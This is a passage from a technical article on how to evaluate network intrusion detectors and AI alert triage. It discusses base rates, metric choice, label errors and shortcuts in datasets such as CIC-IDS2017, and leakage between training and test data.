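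More recent measurements of the base rate are scarce. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey from May, still gives about 0.01%, from a single large SOC. *ADR* (2026) reports on a deployed system that watches companies' AI agents for security problems. Analysts judged 34% of the sessions it sent them to be real incidents, 17% to be correct detections of harmless activity such as authorised penetration tests, and 49% to be false alarms. But an automatic filter had already selected these sessions, so 34% is the filter's precision, and the base rate among all sessions must be much lower.

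Each stage of the process has its own base rate. Connection logs at the Illinois centre are several orders of magnitude larger than its alert log, so attacks are far rarer among flows than among alerts. In the example of a million flows, the base rate is 0.002%. The detector turns those flows into about 1,020 alerts, of which 20 are real, so the triage system that reads them faces a base rate of 2%. If it had Claude Sonnet 4.5's rates, it would escalate about 100 alerts, and one in five would be real. Two imperfect stages can together reach a precision that neither could reach alone, but only if the 8% false-positive rate holds for the harmless flows that the detector has wrongly flagged. Those are probably harder to clear than average, so testers have to measure triage on the detector's own alerts.

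### What each score leaves out

The choice of metric can change which of two detectors scores higher. Suppose a day's traffic consists of 100,000 flows, 100 of them malicious. Detector A flags 90 of the malicious flows and 999 of the harmless ones. Detector B flags 60 malicious flows and 10 harmless ones. A tester then builds a balanced set from the 100 malicious flows and 100 harmless ones drawn at random. Detector A flags one of the harmless flows in this set, and Detector B flags none.

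| | A, real mixture | B, real mixture | A, balanced set | B, balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.99% | 99.95% | 94.5% | 80.0% |
| F1 | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.27 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.65 |

Neither detector has changed, but A does better than B on four of the five measures with the balanced set and worse on the same four with the real mixture. An engineer who tuned a threshold for the best F1 on the balanced set would choose A, and the analysts would get 999 false alarms a day.

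Real classifiers can also have high accuracy without detecting any attacks. Thiyagarajan and Williams (2025), in *Evaluating MCC for Low-Frequency Cyberattack Detection in Imbalanced Intrusion Detection Data*, found that several models were about 99.8% accurate on 36 infiltration flows and 20,000 harmless ones from CIC-IDS2017 but detected none of the infiltrations.

The ROC curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a random attack gets a higher score than a random harmless case, with ties counting half. For a detector that only answers yes or no, the area is (1 + R − F) / 2. The area doesn't depend on the base rate, so it is the same on both sets. But 99% of the curve's width covers false-positive rates above 1%, where few network detectors could run, and A's advantage comes from that region.

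*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) shows the effect in a related problem, detecting AI agents that an attacker has taken over. One detector had an area under the ROC curve of 0.879, but at a threshold chosen for 80% recall, and with 2% of sessions under attack, its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for each true one. With 0.1% of sessions under attack, its precision was 0.4%.

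The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, so it reflects false alarms. Like Campos, *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) recommends the area under this curve when attacks are scarce. This is good advice if the test has a realistic share of attacks. A detector that guesses at random gets an area equal to the base rate, which is 0.5 on the balanced set and 0.001 on the real mixture, so areas from test sets with different shares of attacks are not comparable.

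Matthews correlation uses all four counts (true and false positives and negatives, TP, FP, TN and FN):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no better than guessing. Thiyagarajan and Williams recommend it over accuracy, and their models that found no infiltration scored 0. But it changes with the base rate, as the table shows, and a high value can still mean many false alarms. Their DecisionTable model found all 36 infiltration flows with one false alarm in 20,000 harmless flows, and scored 0.986. At that rate, a million harmless flows a day would produce 50 false alarms, with an exact confidence interval from one to about 280.

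Tsegai and colleagues report the share of dismissed alerts that really were harmless. When attacks are rare, this figure can also overstate how safely a system closes alerts. If one alert in 1,000 is a real attack, a system that dismissed every alert would score 99.9%, even though its recall would be zero. The two figures therefore need to appear together.

### Recall within an alert budget

A SOC that compares A and B needs to know how many attacks each would catch with the staff it has. Recall within an alert budget is the recall a system reaches at a threshold that keeps its daily false alarms within the analysts' budget. If a network produces N harmless cases a day and the analysts can read B_max false alarms, then:

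tolerable false-positive rate = B_max / N

If analysts can handle only 50 false alarms, detector B is the better choice because it catches 60% of the attacks and detector A is unusable at its present threshold. If they can handle 1,000, A is better because it catches 90%. The ranking depends on staffing, which no summary over all thresholds takes into account.

The alert budget depends on how much time analysts have. For example, two analysts who each spend six hours a day on alerts, at ten minutes an alert, can read 72 alerts a day. Alert volumes vary widely. In the survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, 45% of the analysts received fewer than 5,000 alerts a day, while some in large enterprises received more than 100,000.

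Some researchers instead report recall at a fixed false-positive rate. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (2026), for example, uses 1% for attacks on industrial control systems. The same rate produces more false alarms when a detector makes more decisions. In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026), a detector for industrial plants makes one decision every 30 seconds, or 2,880 a day, so a 1% rate would produce about 29 false alarms a day. *BARS* (2026) calculates that the same rate would produce about 100,000 a day on a network with ten million harmless flows a day.

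Testers should fix the threshold before the test, because a threshold picked on the test data meets the false-positive limit by construction. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) set thresholds on three of its ten test environments to keep false positives within ten a day, then applied them unchanged to the other seven. The systems kept most of their recall but exceeded the limit slightly on average, and by more on some days. A threshold set on last month's data will probably keep a system within its limit, but can't guarantee it.

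Recall also needs a stated unit, such as attack items or whole campaigns. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) studied detectors that trace how programs and files on a machine affect one another, and counted how many trained models reached every attack campaign within their 100 highest-ranked items. A model can rank attack items well on average and still miss an entire campaign, which may be the one that matters to a SOC.

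### When a balanced test is good enough

People who build balanced tests can reasonably reply that recall involves only attacks and the false-positive rate only harmless cases, so neither depends on the proportion of attacks in the test. A tester can make half the cases attacks, which gives a tighter estimate of recall, and put the real base rate into the formula afterwards.

The mathematics of the correction is right, and researchers have checked it. *A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection* (2026) used test data with far more attacks than an industrial network would see, calculated precision at lower base rates, and compared the results with test sets resampled to those rates. The two agreed to within 0.1 percentage points. The correction can lower precision sharply. The paper's combined model scored an F1 of 99.36% on one dataset,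 with a false-positive rate of 0.61%. At the 340 flows a second that the researchers measured on their testbed, that rate would produce about two false alerts a second on harmless traffic, or nearly 180,000 a day.

Readers can't correct a score for how rare attacks are if testers publish only accuracy or F1, because nobody can recover recall and the false-positive rate from a single pooled score. *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) adds that both rates have to come from the same detector, decision rule and test set. If a paper quotes its best recall from one threshold and its lowest false-positive rate from another, it reports a combination that the detector doesn't achieve at either threshold.

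The correction also fails if the harmless test cases are not typical. Suppose 99% of harmless flows are routine and a detector flags 0.01% of them. The other 1% are unusual but legitimate, such as backups and vulnerability scans, and the detector flags 5% of those. On a million harmless flows, it raises about 600 false alarms, 500 of them from the unusual flows. A test with only routine flows would predict about 100, and a test in which half the harmless flows were unusual would predict about 25,000. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* found that the mix of harmless cases affected precision as much as the base rate did.

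SIABENCH, the benchmark behind the triage results above, has this weakness. Its harmless alerts come from rules that misfired on laboratory traffic. At the Illinois centre, the largest groups of benign triggers were penetration tests by outside contractors, failures of the logging system, and partners' websites running on the centre's own machines. No laboratory recording contains these, so a model's 8% false-positive rate on SIABENCH is weak evidence of its rate on alerts like the centre's.

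Finally, the harmless cases have to be numerous enough to support a very low rate. By the rule of three, showing that a rate is below F takes about 3 / F harmless cases without a false alarm. A detector that raises a few false alarms needs a larger test. With a budget of 50 false alarms a day, the requirements at 95% confidence are:

| Where the system runs | Tolerable false-positive rate | Harmless cases needed, no false alarms | Harmless cases needed, five false alarms |
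|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 alerts a day | 5% | 59 | about 210 |
| 13,764 alerts a day (the Illinois centre after automatic blocking) | 0.36% | about 820 | about 2,900 |
| 1 million flows a day | 0.005% | 60,000 | 210,000 |
| 10 million flows a day | 0.0005% | 600,000 | 2.1 million |

SIABENCH has 50 harmless alerts, fewer than even the first row requires. A system with a perfect score on them could still make about 800 false escalations a day at the Illinois centre.

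These numbers hold only if the cases are independent, but harmless traffic comes in clumps, as attacks do. One misconfigured printer can produce a thousand identical false alarms, so a tester should spread the harmless cases over many machines and several weeks. Harmless cases are otherwise fairly easy to collect, because attacks are so rare that almost everything on a live network is harmless. To count false alarms, a tester has to investigate only the cases the system flags. Recall is much harder to measure, because a missed attack raises no alert to investigate.

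## Checking the traffic, the labels and give-away clues

Nobody has a complete list of the attacks on a live network, so most testers stage their own in a testbed. They know which flows belong to attacks and can record as many as they like. But the recall and false-positive rate they measure describe the testbed, and correcting for the base rate doesn't change that. Before using either rate, a reader should find out where the normal traffic came from, how the testers labelled the flows, and which clues separate attack flows from normal ones.

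### Where the normal traffic came from

CIC-IDS2017 is a typical testbed dataset. *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, 2021) describes how its makers set up a victim network and a separate attacker network that communicated over the internet. They generated normal traffic with software agents that learned from recordings of real people's network activity, then browsed websites, sent e-mail and transferred files. They picked common attack types from a 2016 McAfee report and launched each one at a set hour, mostly with ready-made tools. The program CICFlowMeter then turned the recorded packets into flows with about 80 features each.

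The method goes back to 1998 and 1999, when MIT's Lincoln Laboratory compared intrusion detectors for DARPA on simulated traffic. In 2000, John McHugh complained that the laboratory had released little evidence that this traffic resembled real traffic. Without such evidence, nobody could tell whether a detector's false alarms in the test predicted its false alarms elsewhere.

Matthew Mahoney and Philip Chan later found a more concrete fault in the 1999 data. Every packet carries a time-to-live value, a counter that the sender's operating system sets to a default and each router lowers by one. The attack packets had values of 126 or 253, while nearly all the others had 127 or 254. A detector could score well by checking this value alone, even though it has nothing to do with how the attacks work.

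According to Goldschmidt and Chudá's *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025), researchers nevertheless relied on KDD'99 and NSL-KDD, two datasets derived from the DARPA recordings, for more than twenty years. This has changed, at least at the leading security conferences, where one of the 45 papers surveyed from 2020 to 2023 used KDD'99 and three used NSL-KDD. CIC-IDS2017 was the most popular public dataset, used by 29% of the papers, and most of those used the original version, which contains errors.

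Goldschmidt and Chudá also downloaded and examined 89 public datasets. Only 17% have purely real normal traffic. Another 71% rely on emulation alone, which means that someone sent packets over a physical or virtual network in order to record them. The makers usually generate this traffic in one of three ways:

- Scripts imitate user profiles, as in CIC-IDS2017. The realism depends on how rich the profiles are.
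- Traffic generators send streams of packets. These are often so monotonous that a detector can easily tell them from attacks.
- People carry out everyday tasks on the test machines, which is the most realistic option and the most expensive.

Some datasets contain no normal traffic at all, and their users have to add it from somewhere else.

A real network differs from all of these in ways that affect false alarms. It has its own users, layout and internet provider, and its traffic follows office hours and changes when someone installs a new device or application. CIC-IDS2017 has 14 hosts and five days of traffic, so it can contain few of the rare but legitimate events that fill a SOC's queue. A false-positive rate from such data is best treated as a lower limit. A detector that raises many false alarms on scripted users will probably do worse on real ones, but raising few is only weak evidence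 that it will do well.

### How the flows got their labels

CIC-IDS2017 labels flows by address and time. A flow is labelled a port scan if it ran between an attacker's machine and a victim's machine during the hours of the port scan. This method takes little effort, and it works if all the traffic between those machines in those hours was part of the attack. Engelen and colleagues checked this against the raw packets.

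They first found a fault in how CICFlowMeter built the flows. A TCP connection, the usual kind for web and e-mail traffic, ends when both sides have sent a FIN packet. CICFlowMeter closed the flow at the first FIN and recorded the remaining packets, usually two, as a new flow with the same label. These leftover flows made up 25.9% of the dataset. Each attack tool left slightly different ones, and a random forest learned to recognise them by header sizes and similar details.

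Many of the remaining attack flows contained no attack. In most of the flows labelled as password guessing on a website, the attacker's machine sent no data. Two out of three botnet flows were attempts by an infected machine to reach its controller that the controller rejected. Engelen and colleagues repaired CICFlowMeter, rebuilt the flows, and gave the empty ones a separate label, "attempted". They then trained a random forest on three quarters of each version and tested it on the rest, counting attempted flows as normal:

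| Label | Flows, original | Flows, corrected | F1, original | F1, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet | 1,956 | 738 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Password guessing on a website | 1,507 | 151 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Cross-site scripting | 652 | 27 | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| SQL injection | 21 | 12 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Slow HTTP flood | 5,499 | 1,742 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Port scan | 158,842 | 159,023 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

Overall accuracy was 0.99 on both versions, so anyone who checked only that figure would have missed all of this. The corrected scores for the rare attacks also rest on very few flows. A quarter of 27 is about seven, and the zero for SQL injection comes from three test flows.

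The jump for the botnet depends on which connections are counted as attacks. Engelen and colleagues argue that a detector that examines one flow at a time can't link an empty connection to an attack, so it shouldn't be penalised for missing one. That is fair to the detector, but a machine that tries and fails to reach its controller is still infected, and a SOC would want to know. The tester should therefore decide before the test whether rejected connections count as attacks, based on what the tester claims the system can do.

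Relabelling can't fix every fault. The Hulk flood, the largest attack in CIC-IDS2017, is supposed to make a web server hold connections open. The version of the tool used for the dataset sent requests to close them, so it did not work as an attack, and Engelen and colleagues advise against using the Hulk class for its intended purpose.

*Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances* (Lanvin and colleagues, 2022) also reports packets in the wrong order, duplicated packets, and attacks that the makers carried out but did not label. *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* (Liu, Engelen and colleagues, 2022) covers the larger CIC-IDS2018 as well and reports errors at many stages in the making of both datasets. The published code, *CNS2022 Code*, rebuilds and relabels the flows from the raw packets and has separate scripts to measure how much the labelling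 errors alone change a score. *Evaluating ML-based anomaly detection across datasets of varied integrity* (Pekar and Jozsa, 2024) compares detection across versions of CIC-IDS2017 and reports anomalies even in the refined ones.

As a result, "CIC-IDS2017" now refers to several different datasets, and two papers that report scores on it may not be comparable. Copies of datasets make comparison even harder. *Lost in Translation*, a May 2026 position paper, reviews a few intrusion datasets on Kaggle, a website where anyone can upload data, and finds severe problems in tracing where they came from. It argues that much of the research on such copies is impossible to compare or reproduce.

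Newer datasets are not necessarily cleaner. *A Structural Analysis of Intrusion Detection System Datasets and Practical Implications*, by da Silva, de Souza Silva and colleagues, examines five datasets that the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity has published since 2023. In three of them, half or slightly more of the records are exact duplicates. One of those three has 55.6 million records, all labelled "NeedManualLabel", so nobody can use it as it stands to score a detector. The most recent of the five, from 2025, has no duplicates or missing values.

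A reader with access to the raw packets can check labels without examining every flow. Flood, Engelen and colleagues (*Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets*, 2024) grouped the flows of each attack type by destination port and by the number of bytes sent each way, then checked the packets of one example from each group against its label. If a tester instead checks 30 random flows with the same label and finds no mistakes, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 10% of the labels of that type are wrong.

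### Clues that give the answer away

Even when the labels are correct, a detector can learn shortcuts instead of learning about attacks. A shortcut is a clue that separates attack from normal cases in the test data but has nothing to do with the attack itself. The time-to-live values in the DARPA data are one example. Testbeds produce many more, because their makers run attacks from a few machines, against a few targets, at fixed hours, with tools at their default settings.

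Flood and colleagues looked for shortcuts and related faults in seven popular datasets covering more than 65 types of attack. They describe six design faults:

| Fault | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor data diversity | The attack repeats with the same settings | Every denial-of-service attack in CIC-IDS2017 requests the same web page |
| Highly dependent features | One or two unrelated features almost decide the verdict | In UNSW-NB15, protocol and time-to-live separate attack from normal flows with 98% accuracy |
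| Unclear ground truth | Background services carry an attack label | In ToN-IoT, 55% of the working denial-of-service flows are ordinary domain-name lookups |
| Traffic collapse | A failed attack leaves near-identical flows | In CIC-IDS2018, the password guessing against a file server hit a closed port |
| Artificial diversity | Network faults make identical attacks look varied | Bot-IoT has a retransmission rate above 34%, against a usual maximum of about 3% |
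| Wrong labels | The flow doesn't do what its label says | CIC-IDS2018 labels whole stages of the infiltration as normal |

Flood and colleagues measured highly dependent features by training a random forest on one feature at a time to tell one type of attack from normal traffic, then keeping the best F1. A single feature gave an F1 of 0.96 or more on nine of the 12 attack types in CIC-IDS2017 that had enough flows for this test. Some of these features may reflect the attack, since a flood sends many packets, but they found few features with such a link to the attack. For example, in CIC-IDS2018 the size of the first receive window, a value that one machine announces when it opens a connection, identifies the Hulk flood almost perfectly. In CIC-IDS2017, a forest using the same feature did not classify any Hulk flow correctly.

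They also re-examined published detectors. LUCID, a neural network for detecting floods, uses 100 values from the first ten packets of each flow and reached an F1 of 0.997 on the floods in CIC-IDS2017. A random forest with only three features (total TCP size, total packet size and duration) also reached 0.997. The main reason is that 97% of the replies to flood requests were within 1% of 11,595 bytes, the size of the one page under attack, and no normal flow had that size. LUCID may still be better on varied traffic, but this test could not have shown that.

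Another detector, CADE, is meant to detect kinds of traffic missing from its training data. Its designers tested it on three attacks from CIC-IDS2018, each of which ran in a narrow time window, and left the capture time among the features. When Flood and colleagues removed the time, F1 fell from 0.87 to 0.12 for password guessing, from almost 1 to 0.76 for Hulk, and from almost 1 to 0.05 for infiltration. On a corrected version of the data, also without the time, F1 was almost 1 for Hulk and infiltration but zero for password guessing. Bad labels and the time shortcut had both affected the scores, and separating their effects required testing both versions of the data with and without the time.

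Researchers who use these datasets rarely check for any of this. Flood and colleagues reviewed 38 papers from well-regarded conferences and, with a few exceptions, found no evidence that the researchers had looked at the raw packets.

### Shortcuts in a dataset from 2026

The same problems appear in current data. Roy and Minu's *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (September 2026) examines CyberFlowIoT-GICAP, a dataset of 3.6 million flows from a testbed of internet-connected devices. It has seven types of attack in 126 recordings. Excluding ARP spoofing, in which the attacker secretly relays other machines' traffic, 99.5% of the attack flows came from a single address. A rule that flags everything from that address would catch at least 91% of all attack flows. The dataset's makers also recorded the attack types on different days, so the date alone is a strong clue.

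Roy and Minu trained four kinds of model and tested them on whole recordings that they had kept out of training, in three random divisions. They gave each model different sets of features. The smallest set described only behaviour, such as volumes, packet sizes and timing between packets. The others added either the capture time or the addresses, ports and protocol details. The scores are the average of the F1 for attacks and the F1 for normal traffic:

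| Model | Behaviour only | Behaviour and capture time | Behaviour, addresses, ports and protocol details |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (decision trees built in sequence) | 92.6% | 99.3% | 88.4% |
| Random forest | 92.6% | 97.4% | 89.1% |
| Neural network | 92.6% | 84.1% | 88.7% |
| Linear model | 90.6% | 90.6% | 89.9% |

The tree-based models gained from the capture time because, unlike linear models, they can split the calendar into separate windows. The clearest case is ARP spoofing, where LightGBM caught 36% of the flows from behaviour alone and 99.5% with the capture time, even though the test and training recordings were separate. Anyone who read only the second figure would conclude that the model detects this attack, when it misses most of the flows from behaviour alone.

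The study also found that models can detect some attacks without shortcuts. Every model except the linear one kept recall above 99.8% on floods, scans and SQL injection using behaviour alone. In DNS beaconing, an infected machine hides short messages to its controller among ordinary domain-name lookups. By contrast, three of the models detected 28% of these flows with all the identifying features and none without them. Roy and Minu attribute the 28% to the attacker's address, but the comparison also removed ports and protocol details, so any of these could be responsible.

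Other differences in the table are less certain. The behaviour-only scores varied by about eight points between the three divisions, more than the gap between the first and last columns. The neural network did worse when it was given the capture time, mainly because it missed many of the floods in some divisions. A shortcut therefore doesn't always raise a score, and a tester who tries only one model can overlook the shortcut.

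### Tests for shortcuts

A reader who has the data can look for shortcuts in an afternoon, without access to the vendor's model.

Evaluators can check how well one feature or one rule does by training a small decision tree on each feature alone, for each type of attack, and comparing the best result with the full model's score on the same held-out data. With 80 features and 14 attack types, that takes 1,120 small trees. If one feature nearly matches the full model, the test can't show that the model has learned anything more difficult. *Castles Built on Sand* (2023) applied minimal methods of this kind to academic security datasets.

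The baseline can also be a plain rule. Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, compared detectors that trace activity on a single machine with a list of the program names and paths seen in training. On four datasets from a later DARPA programme, the list matched or beat the learned detectors on the main measures. These datasets therefore give no reason to prefer the learned detectors, though they don't prove them useless. The same check works on benchmarks of alerts.

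Engelen and colleagues advise removing identifiers before training: the flow's serial number, both addresses, the source port and the capture time. They leave the destination port open to debate, since it shows which service a connection was for. If the score falls sharply without the identifiers, the model was relying on them, but if it doesn't fall, other features may still carry the same information. When Roy and Minu removed only the addresses, LightGBM's score changed by 0.3 points.

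A good score without identifiers may also come from easy data. *NetVAD* (Fürst, Levi and Steindl, 2026) reports that an earlier anomaly detector, which had reached an F1 of 0.91 on ToN-IoT, relied heavily on identifiers. Without identifiers, the paper's own detector reached 0.98, but a simple standard method reached 0.95. Both had false-positive rates between 5% and 6%, which would mean more than 50,000 false alarms a day on a network with a million normal flows a day. The F1 scores could be so high only because nearly all the test flows were attacks.

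Testers can check whether timing gives away the attacks by training a decision tree on each flow's start time alone. The Hulk flood in CIC-IDS2017 produced about 230,000 flows in 17 minutes. If the dataset's 2.3 million normal flows had arrived evenly over five eight-hour days, about 16,000 of them would fall in the same 17 minutes, and a rule that flagged everything in that window would have 100% recall, 93% precision and an F1 of 0.97. If the tree scores this well, the testers should drop the time and any feature that reveals it, such as a running count of connections, and preferably record the attack again at other hours.

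Most kinds of model can report which features influenced their verdicts, and someone who understands the attack should check whether those features make sense. On the original CIC-IDS2017, Engelen and colleagues found that their random forest recognised the botnet by RST packets, which a machine sends to reject a connection, so it had learned to spot failed connections. After the dataset was corrected, the forest recognised the slow HTTP flood by the gaps between packets, which a human analyst would look for because that attack sends fragments of a request at intervals.

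Neural networks are harder to read, so Arthur Jacobs and colleagues (2022) built Trustee, a tool that trains a small decision tree to copy a more complex model's verdicts. An expert can then read the tree. Flood and colleagues credit them with finding specific shortcuts in CIC-IDS2017 and UNSW-NB15. The copy is only useful if it agrees with the original on nearly every flow, so testers should report how often it does. One kind of rule to look for is an exact byte count. In eight of the 11 Heartbleed flows in CIC-IDS2017, the attacker sent exactly 7,920 bytes, and after the corrections all of them have this value. A tree that checks only for 7,920 bytes would classify them all correctly but miss the same attack with a longer message.

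Changing a suspected clue and retesting the model gives stronger evidence than inspection. Flood and colleagues changed the protocol and related timing values of the attack flows in UNSW-NB15 and set their time-to-live to values typical of normal traffic. Every model they tried then classified the attacks as normal. The models had relied on details that an attacker can alter without changing the attack.

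### Why testers still need testbeds

Testers still have good reasons to build testbeds. Real traffic contains private communication, so organisations that share it usually have to disguise the addresses and remove the content, which makes it useless for some detectors. Nobody can be sure that real traffic is free of attacks either, and Goldschmidt and Chudá note that different detectors can give conflicting results on it. In a testbed, the tester knows what happened, can repeat it, and can change one thing at a time.

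Flood and colleagues accept these advantages but point out that the popular datasets don't use them. They ran a Hulk-style flood with 60 combinations of page size and connection speed, whereas CIC-IDS2017 has one. In the most repetitive group of flows, the share of nearly identical pairs fell from 98% to 62%. This took only a script and some computing time, so the lack of variety in existing datasets is mostly a choice.

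Real captures have the opposite strengths. MAWILab, the longest-running one, labels recordings of 15 minutes a day from an internet backbone link, going back to 2001. The recordings cover only about 1% of each day, and the labels come from a combination of older anomaly detectors. A new detector scores well on MAWILab by agreeing with those detectors, whether or not they were right, and loses marks for finding something they missed. Goldschmidt and Chudá add that the project has been inactive since 2015, so its detectors are probably out of date. LuFlow, from Lancaster University, takes its labels from outside lists of known threats, which can't include attackers nobody has reported yet.

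Measuring both rates therefore requires both real traffic and staged attacks. Real traffic is the better source for the false-positive rate, and staged attacks are better for recall, because only the person who launched an attack knows for certain that it happened. Some researchers already record their own attacks and add normal traffic from a public archive.

But mixing attack traffic from one network with normal traffic from another creates new shortcuts, because any difference between the two (time-to-live, connection speed, date) now separates attacks from normal flows. A tester can avoid most of these shortcuts by launching the attacks inside the network that supplies the normal traffic, at varied hours, from machines that also do ordinary work, and against services in use by ordinary users at the time. The one-feature test can then show whether this worked. If a single unrelated feature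 still identifies an attack, the tester has to find the source of the clue and record that attack again.

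## Separating training data from test data

Even with correct labels and varied attacks, a test can be unfair, because the score also depends on how the tester divides the flows between training and testing. The usual method is to shuffle the flows in a dataset, train on 70% and test on the remaining 30%. This works when the flows are independent. But flows from one attack run are often nearly identical, and shuffling puts some of them in the training set and others in the test set.

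### How a random split rewards memory

Suppose a password-guessing attack left 5,000 flows, nearly all with 24 packets and about four kilobytes. A random 70/30 split would put about 3,500 of them in the training set and 1,500 in the test set. A program that stored the training attack flows and flagged anything of almost the same size would catch nearly all 1,500. If the next attacker's tool sent 31 packets per flow, the program would catch none. Learned detectors do not store such a list, but decision trees grown without limit may learn rules almost as narrow.

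When 30% of flows are randomly assigned to the test set, the chance that all n flows from one attack land there is 0.3ⁿ, or about six in a million for ten flows. The detector has therefore trained on part of almost every attack in the test. Ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the shuffled data into ten parts and tests on each in turn, gives a steadier average but has the same fault in every round. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of data from industrial control systems, adds that test scores are inflated more when neighbouring records are more alike and when the detector reads longer stretches of them.

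Test data can also get into training in less obvious ways. Some detectors read flows in groups called windows. If each window holds 20 flows and starts one flow after the previous window, neighbouring windows share 19 flows, which can then end up in both the training and test data. *ST-GAT* (2026) describes this leak and avoids it by starting each window where the last one ended. Testers who copy rare attack flows to balance the classes before splitting the data also put copies in both the training and test data. *A Deployment-Oriented Framework for Explainable AI-Assisted eBPF/XDP Mitigation at the IoT Edge* (2026) therefore advises removing exact duplicates first, and doing all scaling, feature selection and balancing on the training data alone.

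Tuning on the test data is another leak. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measured its effects on 2,047 datasets from many fields. Choosing among model configurations by their test scores raised the area under the ROC curve by 0.040 on average, and reporting only the best random seed raised it by 0.045. Gains of this size can reverse the ranking of two similar detectors.

### Four stricter splits

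A tester can prevent flows from the same source from landing on both sides by splitting larger units:

| Split | What stays on one side | What a good score supports | What the two sides may still share |
|---|---|---|---|
| By session | All flows from one recording | The detector works on a new recording | Another recording of the same scripted attack |
| By attack run | All flows from one attack, start to end | It catches another attack of a known type | The laboratory, the attacker's machine and the tool |
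| By time | Training flows all come before test flows | It keeps working after training ends | An attack run that was under way at the cut |
| By network | All flows from one network | It works where nobody trained it | Attack tools and flow-recording software |

Testers can combine these methods, for example by holding out runs that are also later than all the training data. Normal traffic needs to be separated in the same way, because if a detector trains on Tuesday morning's backups, the rest of Tuesday's backups will closely resemble its training data.

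Roy and Minu compared the first split with a random one, using the same model (LightGBM) and the same features. In one test they held out about a fifth of the recordings of each attack type, and in the other they shuffled all 3.6 million flows:

| Features | Recall, recordings held out | Recall, random flows |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, addresses, ports and protocol details | 80.6% | 93.5% |
| The same without addresses | 79.7% | 93.7% |
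| Behaviour only | 89.3% | 94.5% |
| Behaviour and capture time | 99.9% | 99.4% |

They attribute the gains of 5 to 14 points to models memorising sessions. A simpler explanation for the behaviour-only row is that the held-out recordings had a different mix of attacks from the full dataset. Weighting the recall on each attack type in the held-out recordings by that type's share of the full dataset gives 94.4%, almost exactly the random-split figure. The model recognised floods and scans equally well in new recordings, so the random split gave it little advantage there. The difference in attack mix probably also explains part of the larger gains in the first two rows, but checking this would require the recall for each attack type with those features.

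Precision moved the other way. On behaviour alone, it was 87% with recordings held out and 73% with random flows held out, so a random split does not inflate every score. Neither test strictly separated normal training traffic from normal test traffic. About 850,000 normal flows came from separate background recordings with no session labels. Roy and Minu split these flows 80/20 in both tests, so the detector may have trained on normal flows from the same hours as those in the test.

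### Holding out whole attack runs

Campos applied the second split to the best-known public datasets, UNSW-NB15 and CIC-IDS2017. Campos first set out to reproduce published results on both, using four standard methods at their default settings. On CIC-IDS2017, with a shuffled 70/30 split, a random forest separated attacks from normal traffic with an F1 of 0.997, matching a result published in 2020. A single decision tree did equally well.

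Campos then trained on all the attack runs but one, tested on the run left out, and repeated this until every run had been the test. This part used random forests and XGBoost, which builds decision trees in sequence, on four datasets: UNSW-NB15, CIC-IDS2017, CIC-IDS2018 and CNS-IDS2017, the corrected version of CIC-IDS2017. The table gives the best results for telling attack from normal. The false-positive rates follow from Campos's precision, recall and flow counts:

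| Dataset | Split | Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017 | Random 70/30 | Random forest | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.1% |
| CIC-IDS2017 | Runs held out | Random forest | 0.813 | 0.382 | 0.519 | 2% |
| CIC-IDS2017 | Runs held out | XGBoost | 0.801 | 0.474 | 0.596 | 3% |
| CNS-IDS2017 | Runs held out | XGBoost | 0.989 | 0.912 | 0.949 | 0.3% |
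| CIC-IDS2018 | Runs held out | Random forest | 0.870 | 0.686 | 0.767 | 14% |

The last row's false-positive rate of 14% would produce 140,000 false alarms a day on a network with a million normal flows a day, even though that row looks better than the third. Its precision is high only because Campos cut the normal flows from about 13.5 million to 2 million to reduce class imbalance, which left more attacks than normal flows.

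Models that also had to name the type of attack did worse. On CIC-IDS2017, the model identified none of the infiltration flows and 0.5% of the password-guessing flows. On CIC-IDS2018, XGBoost recognised 0.2% of the distributed-flood flows. A separate XGBoost model trained only to find these floods caught 68% of them, but half of its alerts were false.

On UNSW-NB15, by contrast, with runs held out, the random forest still had a balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of normal flows it labeled normal) of 99.3%. This fell to 38.2% when it had to name the attack. Each attack type in this dataset has four runs from the same laboratory. Splitting by run cannot remove a shortcut that appears in all four, such as the time-to-live values that Flood and colleagues found.

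Another result points to the same weakness. On CIC-IDS2018, models had fairly high recall on cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants a malicious script in a web page. Analysts recognise this attack by suspicious text in the web request, but flow records don't include that text. Campos suspects that the models learned some by-product of how the laboratory staged the attack, such as packet timing or flow length, and expects them to miss real cross-site scripting. The dataset has only two runs of this attack, both from the same laboratory.

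### How much of the drop comes from the split

The fall from 0.997 to 0.596 isn't a reliable measure of how much random splits exaggerate performance, because Campos changed more than the split. The two figures come from different models, and the fall for random forests alone is larger, to 0.519. The first test used default settings and all the normal flows. For the second, Campos limited the depth of the trees, tuned the settings and trained on a reduced sample of normal flows.

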